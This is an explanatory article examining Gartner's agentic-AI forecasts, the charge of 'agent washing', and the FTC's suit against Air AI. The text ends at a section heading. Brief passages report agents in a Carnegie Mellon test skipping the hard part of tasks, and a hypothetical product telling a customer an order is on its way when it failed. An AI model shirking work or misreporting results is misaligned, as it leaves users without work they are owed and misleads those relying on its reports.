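# Gartner's forecasts for agentic AI: work decisions made by agents, canceled projects and "agent washing"

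## Gartner and its October 2024 forecast that agents would make 15% of work decisions

Gartner is a research and advisory company. Companies that buy or sell technology widely quote its forecasts, two of which concern AI agents. An agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps toward a goal, act through tools, check the result and adjust. In October 2024, Gartner forecast that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 (Gartner, 2024). In June 2025, it forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, and it accused many vendors of "agent washing", or selling older products as agents. As of December 2026, neither deadline has passed.

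### Who pays Gartner

According to Gartner's *2025 Annual Report*, the company took in $6.5 billion that year. About $5.1 billion came from its Insights segment, which sells subscriptions to research and access to the analysts who write it. Conferences brought in $645 million and consulting $552 million. Insights had about 13,300 client enterprises at the end of the year.

Most of these clients use technology, but the companies that sell it pay Gartner too. In its report for 2024, Gartner said technology vendors accounted for "a little under one quarter" of its contract value, a measure of the subscriptions in force. Gartner advises vendors on which products to back, how to price them and how to bring them to market. Vendors also rent exhibition space at Gartner's conferences, where they can meet buyers.

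Vendors can also pay to distribute the research. Gartner lets clients share its content outside their company only if they get written approval for a quotation or buy a reprint license. The report behind the 15% forecast reached many readers through vendors' download pages, such as Slack's *Gartner® Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* and IBM's *Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025*. Vendors have little reason to pay for research that would discourage their customers, so an optimistic forecast can reach more people than a skeptical one, even if the analysts wrote both in good faith.

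Some people in the trade worry that vendors' money may also influence Gartner's research. Influencer Relations, a site about dealings with analyst firms, says a vendor cannot buy its way into the Magic Quadrant, Gartner's chart comparing the vendors in a market. But it says spending "clearly has advantages", because vendors learn how to present themselves and analysts get to know their bigger clients better. Shaun Le Geyt, chief information officer of the charity Parkinson's UK, told Tech Monitor about a sales call in an earlier job. He understood that the vendor would pass his remarks on to Gartner, where they might shape a report, and was "really uncomfortable with it".

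Gartner responds that influence over its research has never been for sale. It says its analysts may not own stock in the companies or sectors they cover, and that other analysts review every piece before publication. Vendors sometimes get between four hours and a week to check the facts about their own products before a text is published. Gartner's Ombuds, the office that handles complaints about fairness, wrote in June 2025 that analysts who give paid advice to vendors may not discuss research in progress or coach them on their ratings (Gartner, 2025). Gartner's *Independence and Objectivity* attributes the "vast majority" of revenue to users of technology, which is consistent with the figure of just under a quarter for vendors.

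These rules mostly guard against favoring one vendor over another, so they are less relevant to the 15% forecast, which names no vendor. Gartner does have an interest in the subject. Its executives told shareholders in the 2025 report that AI "creates a long-term growth runway", since clients will need guidance for years. But a forecast of mass cancellations serves that interest about as well as a forecast of mass adoption, and there is no evidence that vendors' money shaped the 15% figure.

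### Planning assumptions and their record

Gartner gives clients many of its forecasts as "strategic planning assumptions", which are dated and numbered statements to use in planning. In *Gartner's Top Strategic Predictions for 2024 and Beyond*, McCartney (2023) advised readers to work out each prediction's time horizon and then watch for "near-term flags" that make it look more or less likely. So clients are supposed to revise the assumptions as evidence comes in. Slack's download page carries Gartner's standard disclaimer that its publications are opinions and should not be taken as statements of fact.

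Gartner used to print probabilities beside its predictions in at least some reports. In a note on database software, Gartner (2006) gave a probability of 0.8 that the market would keep growing strongly through 2010, and 0.7 that the database program MySQL would be a serious choice for critical applications by 2008. Gartner announced the 15% forecast without a probability. A planner given a probability of 0.7 would know to expect failure three times in ten and keep a fallback, but readers of the 15% forecast were given only the date 2028 and have to guess how sure the analysts were.

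Gartner has claimed high accuracy for its past predictions. Around 1999, Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* reported on an internal Gartner study of 400 planning assumptions from 1992. Gartner judged 71% of them accurate, ranging from 68% for enterprise applications and their development to 73% for platforms and operating systems. In October 2016, Daryl Plummer, then its chief of research, claimed 78%, according to CMO's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond*. IT World Canada reported that this figure covered predictions since 2010. By October 2019, the claim had risen to 80% "over the years", according to Computerworld.

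Gartner judged its own forecasts in every case, and none of these accounts lists the forecasts or gives the rule for judging them. The company appears never to have published an item-by-item record. In *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, Campbell (2015) complained of having seen no track record from Gartner or its competitors IDC and Forrester. Campbell, who wrote for another competitor, Nucleus Research, claimed that 94.2% of that firm's 120 predictions were accurate, but didn't list them either. Forrester does publicly review some of its successes and failures, as in *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?*

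Even a full list would be hard to score. Some forecasts were clearly wrong. In 1992, Gartner expected ATM, a networking technology, to be the norm on desktops in large enterprises by 1997, and it was not. But when Computerworld reviewed the predictions of the mid-1990s, it found many too cautiously worded to call right or wrong. It also noted that a forecaster can score 100% by stating the obvious in general terms. A score of 71% or 80% therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the predictions were.

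### Agents, assistants and scripted software

The 15% forecast depends on distinguishing agents from two older kinds of office software. Suppose a supplier bills a company for 100 chairs but the warehouse has received only 90.

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats a fixed series of steps in other programs. For example, an RPA script copies the supplier's number and the amount from an invoice into the accounting program, then compares the quantity on the invoice with the delivery record. If the quantities differ, the script puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk. If the supplier redesigns its invoices, the script may copy the wrong field until somebody rewrites it.

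An AI assistant answers questions or drafts text on request and leaves a person to act. The clerk gives it both documents and asks what is wrong. It replies that ten chairs are missing and drafts an email to the supplier. The clerk still decides whether to send the email and how much to pay.

With an agent, the clerk only sets the goal of settling the week's invoices, and the agent works out the steps without a script. It finds the mismatch, pays for 90 chairs, writes to the supplier about the other ten and looks for a reply the next day. If the supplier shows that the missing chairs came on a second truck, the agent checks the later delivery record and pays for them.

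Agentic AI is Gartner's name for systems of this last kind, which "autonomously plan and take actions to meet user-defined goals". In a passage that IBM quotes, the client report contrasts them with earlier language models, which acted on people's prompts and could not act on their own "initiative". But SemiWiki's summary of the same report, *Gartner Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* (2025), treats agency as a spectrum in which software may observe, recommend, act once a person approves, or act at once with the option of undoing the step. A company could set up the invoice agent at any of these levels.

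### The forecast of October 21, 2024

Gartner announced the forecast at its IT Symposium/Xpo, a conference for technology executives, in Orlando, Florida. Agentic AI was first on its list of ten technology trends for 2025. Gartner predicted that by 2028 at least 15% of "day-to-day work decisions" would be made "autonomously through agentic AI", up from 0% in 2024. The announcement cited no survey and described no calculation.

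The client report, by the analyst Tom Coshow and six colleagues, came out the same day. In it, Gartner also forecast that by 2028 agentic AI would be part of 33% of enterprise software applications, up from less than 1% in 2024, and that "machine customers", AI agents that do the shopping, would replace 20% of the interactions at online storefronts meant for human readers. AgilePoint's *Agentic AI Among Gartner® Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* repeats both forecasts alongside the 15%. AgilePoint also quotes the report's warning that agents will act on plans they make from a company's own data, and that this "will be dangerous" unless the company invests in the skills and technology to make them trustworthy.

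The 33% forecast for applications does not support the 15% forecast for decisions, because an application counts as including agentic AI once its vendor ships the feature, even if no customer turns it on. Shops that can tell software from human visitors could in principle measure the storefront figure. Work decisions are harder to count because companies do not ordinarily log them.

Some vendors and websites made small changes to the wording when they repeated the forecast. Slack refers to 15% of "work decisions", omitting "day-to-day". SemiWiki leaves out "through agentic AI", so any automatic decision would seem to count. Gartner repeated the forecast in June 2025.

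### Whether anyone could measure the 15%

A hypothetical company could pass Gartner's 15% mark by installing an agent that sends customer-support tickets to the right teams. If staff make 40,000 decisions a day and the agent handles 8,000 tickets, the agent makes 8,000 of 48,000 daily decisions, or 16.7%.

Now weight the decisions by time. At 3 minutes each, the staff's decisions take 120,000 minutes. The agent needs 15 seconds for a ticket, so its 8,000 tickets take 2,000 minutes. Its share is 2,000 of 122,000 minutes, or 1.6%. Nothing about the company has changed except the method of counting, and the result has fallen by a factor of ten. Other choices that look just as reasonable move it again:

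| How to count | Calculation | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Each ticket is one decision | 8,000 / 48,000 | 16.7% |
| Decisions count by the time they take | 2,000 / 122,000 minutes | 1.6% |
| Each ticket is three decisions: topic, urgency and team | 24,000 / 64,000 | 37.5% |
| A person approves each ticket, so the decision is the person's | 0 / 48,000 | 0% |
| The total includes nine similar companies with no agent | 8,000 / 408,000 | 2.0% |

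The third row shows how much the forecast depends on what counts as a decision. Sorting a ticket and closing a factory could each count as one, though "day-to-day" presumably excludes closing a factory. It is unclear whether the total includes choices that a clerk makes in a second, almost without noticing.

It is also unclear how to count decisions that a person must approve. If a clerk confirms every ticket with one click and never disagrees, the agent is effectively making the decisions, but a strict count would exclude them. In a release about another forecast, Gartner (2026) separated assistive AI from newer systems by whether the software has "delegated authority". The clerk's agent would fail that test because it must wait for the click. The test works less well for an agent that acts alone within a detailed company policy, since one could argue that the manager who wrote the policy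 made the decision.

Gartner's announcement also does not specify whose decisions the forecast covers. It could cover all workers worldwide, only office workers, or only the staff of the large organizations that buy Gartner's research. Including farms and building sites would lower the share, and including software companies would probably raise it.

The baseline of 0% brings in a further condition. Long before 2024, banks' software was blocking suspicious card payments with no person involved, and stock systems were reordering goods when shelves ran low. If these were autonomous work decisions, the share in 2024 was well above zero. The baseline makes sense only under a definition that leaves them out, for instance because such programs apply a rule or a risk score and do not plan toward a goal. (The zero is probably rounded, given that the same research put applications with agentic AI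 at "less than 1%" and not at none.)

Under that definition, a bank that replaces its old fraud software with an agent raises its share of agent decisions, even though its employees decide as much as before. It is also unclear whether the older software's decisions belong in the total. If the company in the example also ran two million automatic card checks a day, counting them would cut the agent's share from 16.7% to 0.4%.

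Checking the forecast would require a defined group of companies, a list of decision types, and a test of autonomy, such as whether an action takes effect without prior human approval. It would also require a 2024 count made by the same rules.

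## The June 2025 forecast that over 40% of projects would be canceled

On June 25, Gartner (2025) predicted that "over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled by the end of 2027" because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Canceled projects should be easier to count than work decisions, since a company usually knows when it has stopped paying for something, but Gartner did not define a project or a cancellation. It also gave no probability for the forecast and no share for each cause.

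### Anushree Verma's reasoning

Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst quoted in the release, said most agentic AI projects at the time were early experiments or proofs of concept, small trials to see whether a system can work before regular use. She thought hype was driving most of them and that companies often used agents for the wrong tasks. Hype could also hide the cost of running agents at scale, so projects stalled after the trial.

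Verma also thought the models of mid-2025 could not reach complex business goals on their own or follow "nuanced instructions over time". The Stack's report on the forecast cited a Carnegie Mellon University test in which researchers staffed a mock company with AI agents. The best agents completed about 30% of their tasks. Some skipped the hard part of a task, and others got stuck on pop-up windows. Much stronger models have since replaced those, so this argument has lost more of its force than the one about choosing the wrong tasks.

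Gartner's clients could read more in a report called *Emerging Tech: Avoid Agentic AI Failure: Build Success Using Right Use Cases*. The technology reseller Insight offered it to customers in August 2025. Insight's *Analyst report Gartner* (2025) names misapplication as a top reason for failure, because organizations buy complex systems to keep up with trends when simpler ones would do. The software vendor ARIS also offered the report, presenting it in *Avoid Agentic AI Failure by Choosing the Right Use Cases* as advice for product leaders. So vendors sometimes spread Gartner's pessimistic research too, perhaps because a warning about failure helps them sell products that promise to prevent it.

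Verma returned to the subject that October in the Harvard Business Review. According to Capacity Building's summary, *Why Agentic AI Projects Fail*, she told leaders to start from a business result, judge honestly whether the technology was ready, and choose simpler software where it was good enough.

### How a project ends after a successful trial

Even if the invoice agent described earlier correctly settled several hundred old invoices in a trial, any of Gartner's three causes could still end the project.

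Costs can rise sharply after the trial. In Computer Weekly's *Why 50% of GenAI projects fail*, the Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran explains that the fee for each use of a model looks negligible in a trial but adds up across thousands of users and hundreds of tasks. Verma's release also cites the expense of connecting agents to older systems. Suppose an agent saves $1 per invoice, the company handles 50,000 invoices a year, and connecting the agent to the accounting program costs $200,000. The company needs four years to earn that back. If supervising the agent also costs $1 per invoice, the company never recovers the money and may cancel the agent even though it works as well as it did in the trial.

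A project can also save money without the team being able to prove it at the next budget review, because nobody measured how long the clerks spent on invoices before the team installed the agent. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* describes projects without measurable value as "easy targets when budgets tighten". The agent must also do better than cheaper alternatives. If 95% of invoices match the delivery record, a script can settle those, and the agent is useful only for the other 5%. Replacing the agent with a script might then be the right decision.

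Risk matters more once the agent handles real money. In the trial it worked on copies, so a mistake did no harm, but in regular use it could pay the wrong supplier. The company's lawyers and security staff will want payment limits, a record of every step and a way to reverse errors. Le Fil IA's *Les entreprises qui réussissent avec les agents IA limitent leur autonomie* (2026), a French summary of a VentureBeat article, explains that when an agent errs partway through a long task, finding the faulty decision can require a full investigation. Legal and compliance teams therefore block some projects that work technically. Adding the missing controls costs money, so a company might record the same cancellation under either risk or cost.

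Verma advised companies to use agents for tasks that need decisions, automation for routine workflows and assistants for simple retrieval. In the invoice department, a script would process the matching invoices, an assistant would look up a supplier's payment terms, and an agent would handle the disputed deliveries. Gartner's *The AI Agent Reality Check* (2026) later narrowed this advice, recommending agents for changeable tasks in which errors do little harm. Handling disputed deliveries is changeable enough to qualify, but a company might not want to risk wrong payments.

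### Why the release could repeat the 15% forecast

Gartner repeated its forecast about work decisions in the same release. The two forecasts are compatible because the share of projects canceled doesn't determine the share of decisions that agents make. If the hypothetical company with the ticket-sorting agent had tried ten agents and canceled the other nine, its cancellation rate would be 90%, but the remaining agent would still make 16.7% of its decisions. Companies can also start new projects to replace the ones they cancel.

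This doesn't make the forecast of 15% any more likely to come true. Each cancellation removes an agent that might have made decisions, so the remaining agents and any new ones would have to make more decisions to reach that share.

### The webinar poll

The only survey in the release was a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Of these, 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% conservatively, and 8% not at all. The remaining 31% were waiting or unsure.

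In total, 61% reported some investment, but none of the answers concerned cancellation. The 42% is the share of organizations that were spending cautiously, and its closeness to the forecast's "over 40%" is a coincidence.

The respondents were also self-selected. People who attend a Gartner webinar are probably more interested in new technology than most, and several may have come from the same company. Gartner did not give the webinar's topic or say how much money counted as "significant". The poll suggests that many interested organizations were spending something on agents in early 2025. Gartner published no calculation for the 40% figure, so it presumably comes from the analysts' judgment, perhaps informed by conversations with clients.

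### Gartner's earlier forecast about generative AI

Eleven months earlier, Gartner (2024) had made a similar forecast about generative AI, the broader class of systems that produce text, images or code. It predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of these projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. It gave the same three causes plus poor data quality. That release also included a survey of 822 business leaders, but the results were about benefits. Respondents reported average cost savings of 15.2% and a productivity improvement of 22.6%. Horwath HTL's *The GenAI abandonment landscape* nevertheless presents the survey as the basis of the 30% forecast.

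Gartner has since put the actual share of canceled projects at 50% or more. Its later statement repeats the forecast's four causes in the same order and nearly the same words. Gartner says it analyzed "hundreds of GenAI implementations" to find out why projects ended, but it does not explain how it counted the ones that did. Gartner was judging its own forecast, as it did in its older accuracy claims.

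If the 50% is sound, "at least 30%" was correct but not very useful, because a company that planned to lose three projects in ten would typically have lost five. "Over 40%" is open-ended in the same way, since both 41% and 90% would satisfy it. The 50% also makes the later forecast look less dramatic, because generative AI projects, by Gartner's own count, went on to exceed the rate it was predicting for agents.

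### How often companies cancel ordinary IT projects

The best-known cancellation rate for ordinary IT projects is probably too high. In 1994, the Standish Group surveyed 365 IT executives and reported that companies had canceled 31.1% of projects during development. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold later found that Standish's way of choosing and questioning respondents probably gave too much weight to troubled projects.

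El Emam and Koru surveyed IT departments around the world about their projects in 2005 and again in 2007. In *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008), they concluded that most software projects deliver and that talk of a "software crisis" was perhaps exaggerated. *The risk factors affecting to the software quality failures* (Gamage, 2017) gives their rates for projects canceled before delivering anything as 15.5% in 2005 and 11.5% in 2007. They used a web survey, so they may also have had a selection problem, but they did at least ask about cancellation.

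Most other estimates are similar. *Simulating the Software Development Lifecycle* (2023) quotes the writer Robert Charette's estimate that organizations abandon 5% to 15% of IT projects before or shortly after delivery. Jørgensen (2015), in *Suksess og fiasko i offentlige IKT-prosjekter*, a Norwegian review of the research, estimates that about 10% of IT development spending produces nothing. His estimate draws partly on El Emam and Koru, so it is not fully independent of theirs. BCS's *A study in project failure* reports a higher rate. Organizations canceled 51 (23.8%) of the 214 projects it covers, which ran in the European Union between 1998 and 2005, and more than half of the cancellations came during the design stage.

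A fair base rate is therefore between 10% and 25%, and Gartner's 40% is at least one and a half times as high. But all 214 projects in the BCS study had already passed a feasibility stage, whereas Verma said most agentic projects were still experiments. Companies run trials to find out whether to continue, so they would probably cancel a larger share of trials than of approved projects. A 40% cancellation rate would not, on its own, show that agents do worse than other new software did at the same stage.

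Some surveys count organizations instead of projects, which produces much higher numbers. ITPro's *IT project failure rife, survey finds* reports that 43.3% of almost 400 IT professionals said their organization had recently canceled IT projects. This figure doesn't measure the share of projects canceled, because an organization that cancels one project out of 50 counts the same as one that cancels all 50. The article nevertheless opens by claiming that nearly half of IT projects never reach full implementation.

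### Which projects belong in the count

Gartner's forecast could refer to the projects under way in June 2025 or to every project that companies start before the end of 2027. The choice can decide the result. Suppose 100 projects were running when Gartner made the forecast and companies started another 900 afterwards:

| Projects | Number | Canceled by the end of 2027 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in June 2025 | 100 | 45 | 45% |
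| Started later | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 135 | 13.5% |

The forecast comes true for the first group but is far too high for all the projects together. For the overall rate to pass 40%, companies would have to cancel more than 355 of the 900 newer projects. Many of those would be only months old at the deadline, with little time to run over budget or fall short of expectations. Counting every project therefore lowers the rate in a fast-growing field. Verma's remarks about projects "right now" suggest that she meant the first group, but the forecast doesn't specify a group.

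The meaning of "canceled" is just as unclear. Sbeglia Nin's *Gartner: More than 40% of agentic AI projects will fail by 2027* gives the example of Klarna, a Swedish payments company that paused some hiring and used AI for customer service. Klarna started hiring people for those jobs again after its chief executive said the AI's work was of "lower quality". This was a cancellation only if Klarna also stopped using the AI. Someone counting cancellations would also need a rule for projects that companies pause, merge with others or rebuild with simpler software.

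### How the forecast changed in retelling

Many of those who repeated the forecast replaced "canceled" with "fail". The Stack did so in its article, and Sbeglia Nin's headline uses "fail" although the text uses "cancelled". The two words cover different projects, since a company may keep an agent that misses all its goals or cancel a cheap trial after learning what it needed to know. Beam AI's *40% of Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* goes further and promises to help readers join "the successful 60%", which treats every surviving project as a success. In *The Agent Trap*, Basu refers to projects that companies will cancel or that will "fail to reach production", which would include a trial that drags on for years without being canceled.

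Some coverage also changed the number or the date. The National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* turned "over 40%" into a majority. PEX Network wrote in a headline that "almost half" of projects would be scrapped "by 2028", which some readers will take to mean the end of 2028, a year after Gartner's deadline. CIO.com's *Why most agentic AI projects stall before they scale* (2026) quotes Verma's remark that most projects "right now" are early experiments, which Gartner had published eight months earlier.

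Two retellings from 2026 changed which projects the forecast covers. Enterprise DNA's *Winning with AI Agents Means Limiting What They Can Do Alone* applies it to projects "running today". Le Fil IA applies it to projects "currently in production" and dates it to mid-2026. The production wording makes the forecast far more alarming, because a system in production has already passed its trial, while most of the projects Verma described had not. The wrong date also makes the forecast easier to confuse with a separate prediction by Gartner (2026) that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027. That prediction is about enterprises rather than projects, and it includes agents that lose some autonomy but may stay in use.

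Beam AI, which sells agents, also misdescribed the evidence, claiming that the three causes emerged from a survey of "over 3,400 enterprise leaders". These are evidently the 3,412 webinar attendees, whose published answers were about investment.

Retellings of the forecast changed Gartner's stated causes more than anything else. Cyprus Mail left out inadequate risk controls. Deloitte, a consulting firm, cited the June 2025 release but wrote that Gartner expects the projects to fail "because legacy systems can't support modern AI execution demands". Gartner mentions older systems in that release as a source of difficulty and expense, not as the reason for the 40%. DesignRush's *Gartner Warns* mainly blames companies for automating workflows that were already broken. Basu, an executive at the cloud provider Oracle, lists a lack of standard protocols and "innovation theater", then blames poor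 data for failed pilots, citing a study by the automation vendor UiPath. Poor data may well end some agentic projects, but Gartner listed it as a cause in its 2024 forecast about generative AI, not in the 2025 forecast.

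## The charge of "agent washing" and the count of 130 real vendors

In the release that forecast the cancellations, Gartner accused many vendors of adding to the hype through "agent washing", which it defined as rebranding existing products, such as AI assistants, RPA and chatbots, "without substantial agentic capabilities". It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were "real".

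"Thousands" has to mean at least 2,000, so by this estimate no more than 6.5% of the vendors were real. The others were not necessarily all agent washing, because Gartner's definition covers only renamed existing products. A start-up that built a simple chatbot in 2025 and called it an agent from the start would not be a real agent vendor, but it would not have rebranded anything either.

### Where the term comes from

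The term follows "greenwashing", making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. GZERO Media's *What is “human-washing”?* lists pinkwashing and sportswashing as similar terms. The closest model is "AI washing", which the law firm Debevoise uses for companies that overstate how much they use AI or what their AI can do. According to ITPro's *‘Agent washing’ is here*, people in the technology industry had complained about AI washing since the generative AI boom began, nearly three years before Gartner's release.

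ITPro credits Gartner with the term "agent washing", but it is unclear whether Gartner was the first to use it. Anyone who knew the phrase "AI washing" could easily have come up with it.

The meaning of "agent washing" has already widened. Debevoise's *Agent Washing* (2026) also applies the term to companies that have real agents but exaggerate how well they work or fail to disclose their risks. By that definition, even one of Gartner's 130 vendors could be agent washing.

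### What Gartner published about the 130

Gartner's release did not list the 130 vendors, give the criteria for choosing them or explain how the analysts counted. So buyers can't use the number to choose a supplier, and vendors can't tell from the release whether they qualified. Gartner sells research to both vendors and buyers, so readers might reasonably want to know which vendors it counted.

Gartner's estimate of 130 was for vendors, but some outlets misreported it. ITPro reported that "just 130 real agentic AI products exist", and PYMNTS's *How to Recognize ‘Agent Washing’ Before AI Leaves You out to Dry* referred to 130 real "systems". One vendor may sell several products, only some of which are agents. Gartner also didn't claim in the release to have tested any products. Cyprus Mail and The Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled* reported the estimate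 correctly.

The software vendor Kore.ai changed Gartner's claim in a different way. Its page *Agent washing*, last updated in October 2026, says that "only 130 vendors" offer genuine agentic capability and that the rest are repackaging what they already had. Kore.ai leaves out Gartner's "about" and accuses thousands of vendors, where Gartner accused "many vendors".

### Why the count depends on a threshold

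Gartner's definition depends on the word "substantial". Debevoise points out that people use "agent" for a chatbot that makes a single request to another program, for a system that plans and acts across a company's software, and for anything in between. Gartner must have drawn a line somewhere between those extremes, but the release doesn't specify where.

Suppose 3,000 vendors sell products they call agents. Of these, 1,500 have a product that can act in another program, 400 of those have one that can also choose its own steps, and 90 of the 400 have one that can also detect a failed step and try something else. The number of real vendors is then 1,500, 400 or 90, depending on which of these abilities an agent must have. The count also depends on whether one qualifying product is enough to make a vendor real.

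Vendors also disagree about what counts as agentic. *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) describes an essay in which Palmer, a consultant and media professor at Syracuse University, compared how seven vendors use the phrase "agentic marketing". Bloomreach uses it to mean giving a system "a goal instead of a script". Klaviyo's definition includes a person's approval, which Amazon's guide leaves out. Palmer concluded that the phrase means whatever the vendor "needs it to mean".

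### Gartner's four levels of autonomy

In May 2026, alongside a forecast about companies that scale back their agents, Gartner divided agents into four levels:

| Level | What the software may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read certain data and show the results to the user who asked | Decide and act |
| Advise | Read data and propose drafts or actions | Review every output and carry out the actions |
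| Act with approval | Change data, send messages or alter settings | Approve each action beforehand |
| Act autonomously | Act within set limits | Review exceptions, logs and overall results |

Gartner designed the levels to help companies decide how tightly to control each agent. They depend on what the software has permission to do, not on how well it can plan. For example, a script that refunds every lost parcel worth less than $20 without asking anyone has the permissions of the highest level, though it plans nothing. A very capable agent with read-only access would be at one of the two lowest levels.

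The top two levels can also be hard to tell apart in practice, as with the clerk who confirms every ticket with one click. Shiva Varma, the Gartner analyst quoted in the release, warned that human approval can degrade under time pressure or fatigue.

The levels also loosen Gartner's use of "agent". Its examples for the lower two levels include summarizing documents and drafting emails, which AI assistants do. In June 2025, Gartner had named assistants among the products that vendors were passing off as agents. A vendor that sells an email-drafting assistant could now cite Gartner to call the product an "advise agent".

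### Testing a customer-service product

The word "agent" is especially confusing in customer service, where companies have long used it for the people who answer the phone. Marr, in *What Is AI Agent Washing*, notes that AI customer service agents are often chatbots that can only give advice or pass the customer to a person.

Suppose an online shop is considering a product that its vendor calls an agent. A customer writes that her lamp has not arrived and she needs it by Friday. A chatbot might reply with a link to the tracking page. An agent would look up the order, see that the courier had lost the parcel and order a replacement by express delivery. If the lamp turned out to be out of stock, the agent would offer her a similar one or a refund.

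The shop could test each of these abilities separately, using a copy of its order system so that mistakes do no harm:

| Question | What the buyer could ask to see |
|---|---|
| Does it choose its own steps? | Two complaints that start alike but have different causes, such as a lost parcel and a wrong address, with a log of the steps taken for each |
| Does it act in other systems? | The replacement order in the copy of the order system, placed by the product itself |
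| Does it check results? | A case in which the warehouse program rejects the order, to see whether the product still tells the customer that the lamp is on its way |
| Does it change its plan? | A case in which the lamp sells out halfway through, to see whether the product offers something else or keeps sending the same order |

The buyer should choose the cases, since a vendor could write a script for any complaint it knew about in advance. The second test isn't enough by itself, because RPA can also act in other systems. According to Rijo, Anthony Katsur, who heads IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, said the organization was seeing "APIs being relabeled as agents". An API lets one program send requests to another, so it can carry out an action but can't decide which one to take.

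A product can also pass some tests and fail others. If it orders the replacement and checks that the order went through, but only by following a fixed script, it is good automation mislabeled as an agent. A product that chooses its own steps but never checks whether they worked is closer to an agent and probably more dangerous to use.

Palmer's essay proposes four other questions: who decides the steps, who approves the actions, whether the system learns, and whom it works for. Only the first overlaps with the tests above. The second is about permission, like Gartner's levels. The third is separate from planning, since a product could plan well without learning from one customer to the next.

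Constellation Research, another analyst firm, has gone further than Gartner by rating products by name. Its *Agentic AI Washing* (2026) rates three Oracle database products against an "Agentic AI-Washing Checklist". These ratings are more useful to a buyer than a total for the whole market, and the vendor can dispute them.

### The case against Air AI

Regulators have acted against false claims about AI products, including at least one marketed as an agent. In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company Air AI. DLA Piper's *FTC’s latest AI-washing case* (2025) counted the suit as the agency's twelfth AI-washing case since 2024 and possibly the first consumer protection case about the marketing of agentic AI.

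Air AI sold business coaching together with software, including a phone-call program sometimes called Odin. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the company advertised that Odin could hold phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes and "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications". It also claimed that the software needed "zero management". The coaching and software package cost $15,000 to $30,000, and a license to resell Odin cost up to $100,000.

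The FTC alleged that some buyers of the package never received Odin at all. For others, it often could not place calls to businesses, schedule appointments or take down an email address. Customers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask. One license holder spent months preparing a test version for a building company. The test version read aloud parts of its script that it was not supposed to, hung up on people and made up answers to questions the script did not cover. If these allegations are right, Odin could barely do the work of a scripted chatbot.

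But much of the complaint concerns promises about money, which would have been deceptive whatever the software could do. The FTC alleged that Air AI took in roughly $19 million by making false claims about what customers would earn and offering refund guarantees that it rarely honored. The agency put customers' losses at up to $100,000 in the complaint, but at up to $250,000 when it announced the suit (FTC, 2025).

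The two sides settled, and the FTC filed the proposed order with the court on March 24, 2026. The FTC said the order included an $18 million judgment, but that Air AI's operators would pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any goods or services. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* adds that the reduction depends on the defendants having told the truth about their finances. Such an order takes effect once a judge signs it, and the FTC's website lists the case as pending. Because the parties settled, the allegations were not tested at trial.

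On the day it sued Air AI, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with Click Profit, which had promised to build and run online stores with an "AI-backed bot". DLA Piper reports that the orders ban the defendants from selling business opportunities and impose judgments of $7.3 million and $13.6 million, both partly suspended.

### False claims and loose labels

The FTC did not have to define an agent to bring its case against Air AI, because whether the software could record an email address was a question of fact. Debevoise makes the same point about claims to investors. A claim that a product "assists with analysis" is hard to disprove, but a claim that it "reviews contracts" can be checked against its failure rate and how much of the work people still do.

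The word "agentic" is much harder to challenge on its own, because vendors, analysts and lawyers define it differently. Marr allows that a wrong label may be "a matter of semantics", with no intention to mislead. If the shop's supplier calls its chatbot an agent but states plainly that it only answers questions, the buyer still knows what it is getting despite the loose label. But a claim that the chatbot issues refunds when it doesn't is false, whatever the product is called. Gartner's count of 130 real vendors doesn't distinguish between these cases.

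Debevoise advises companies to define "agent" internally before using the word in public and to keep test results that support their claims. It also says a company should not advertise "autonomous execution" if a person must approve the messages its software sends.

Vendors can also cite Anushree Verma's advice to choose simpler software where it is good enough. If most of the shop's customers only want to know where their parcel is, a program that looks up tracking numbers can answer them cheaply and can't send anyone the wrong lamp. The shop loses out only if it pays an agent's price for that program.

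Some of the strongest complaints about agent washing come from vendors. In *The quiet spread of AI agent washing in customer service*, Kosub (2025) wrote that many so-called agents can't plan, adapt or decide. Kosub runs Parloa, which competes in the market for customer service AI. The criticism may be accurate, but a vendor that makes it is also advertising its own product.

### Whether the count still holds in late 2026

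People still use Gartner's estimate, though it is almost a year and a half old. It appears on Kore.ai's page, and the only market figures in Palmer's November 2026 essay come from Gartner's June 2025 estimates.

The estimate was bound to become outdated quickly because vendors can update online software at any time. A product that could not recover from a failed step in mid-2025 may now be able to because its vendor has connected it to a stronger model. The number of real vendors has therefore probably risen.

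The share of real vendors could have risen or fallen, because more companies now use the "agent" label. In September 2026, for example, Amazon renamed its advertising platform Amazon Ads Agent. If the number of real vendors had grown from 130 to 1,000 while the total grew from 3,000 to 30,000, the share would have fallen from 4.3% to 3.3%. Nobody else can repeat the count to check the current share without Gartner's criteria.

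## How the forecasts stand against the evidence to December 2026

Since August 2025, Gartner, software vendors and university researchers have published many figures on how companies use agents. The figures discussed here do not directly measure what either forecast predicts. Most count organizations, whereas the cancellation forecast is about projects and the 15% forecast is about decisions. But they help show what would have to happen for each forecast to come true.

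### Low success in Gartner's own surveys

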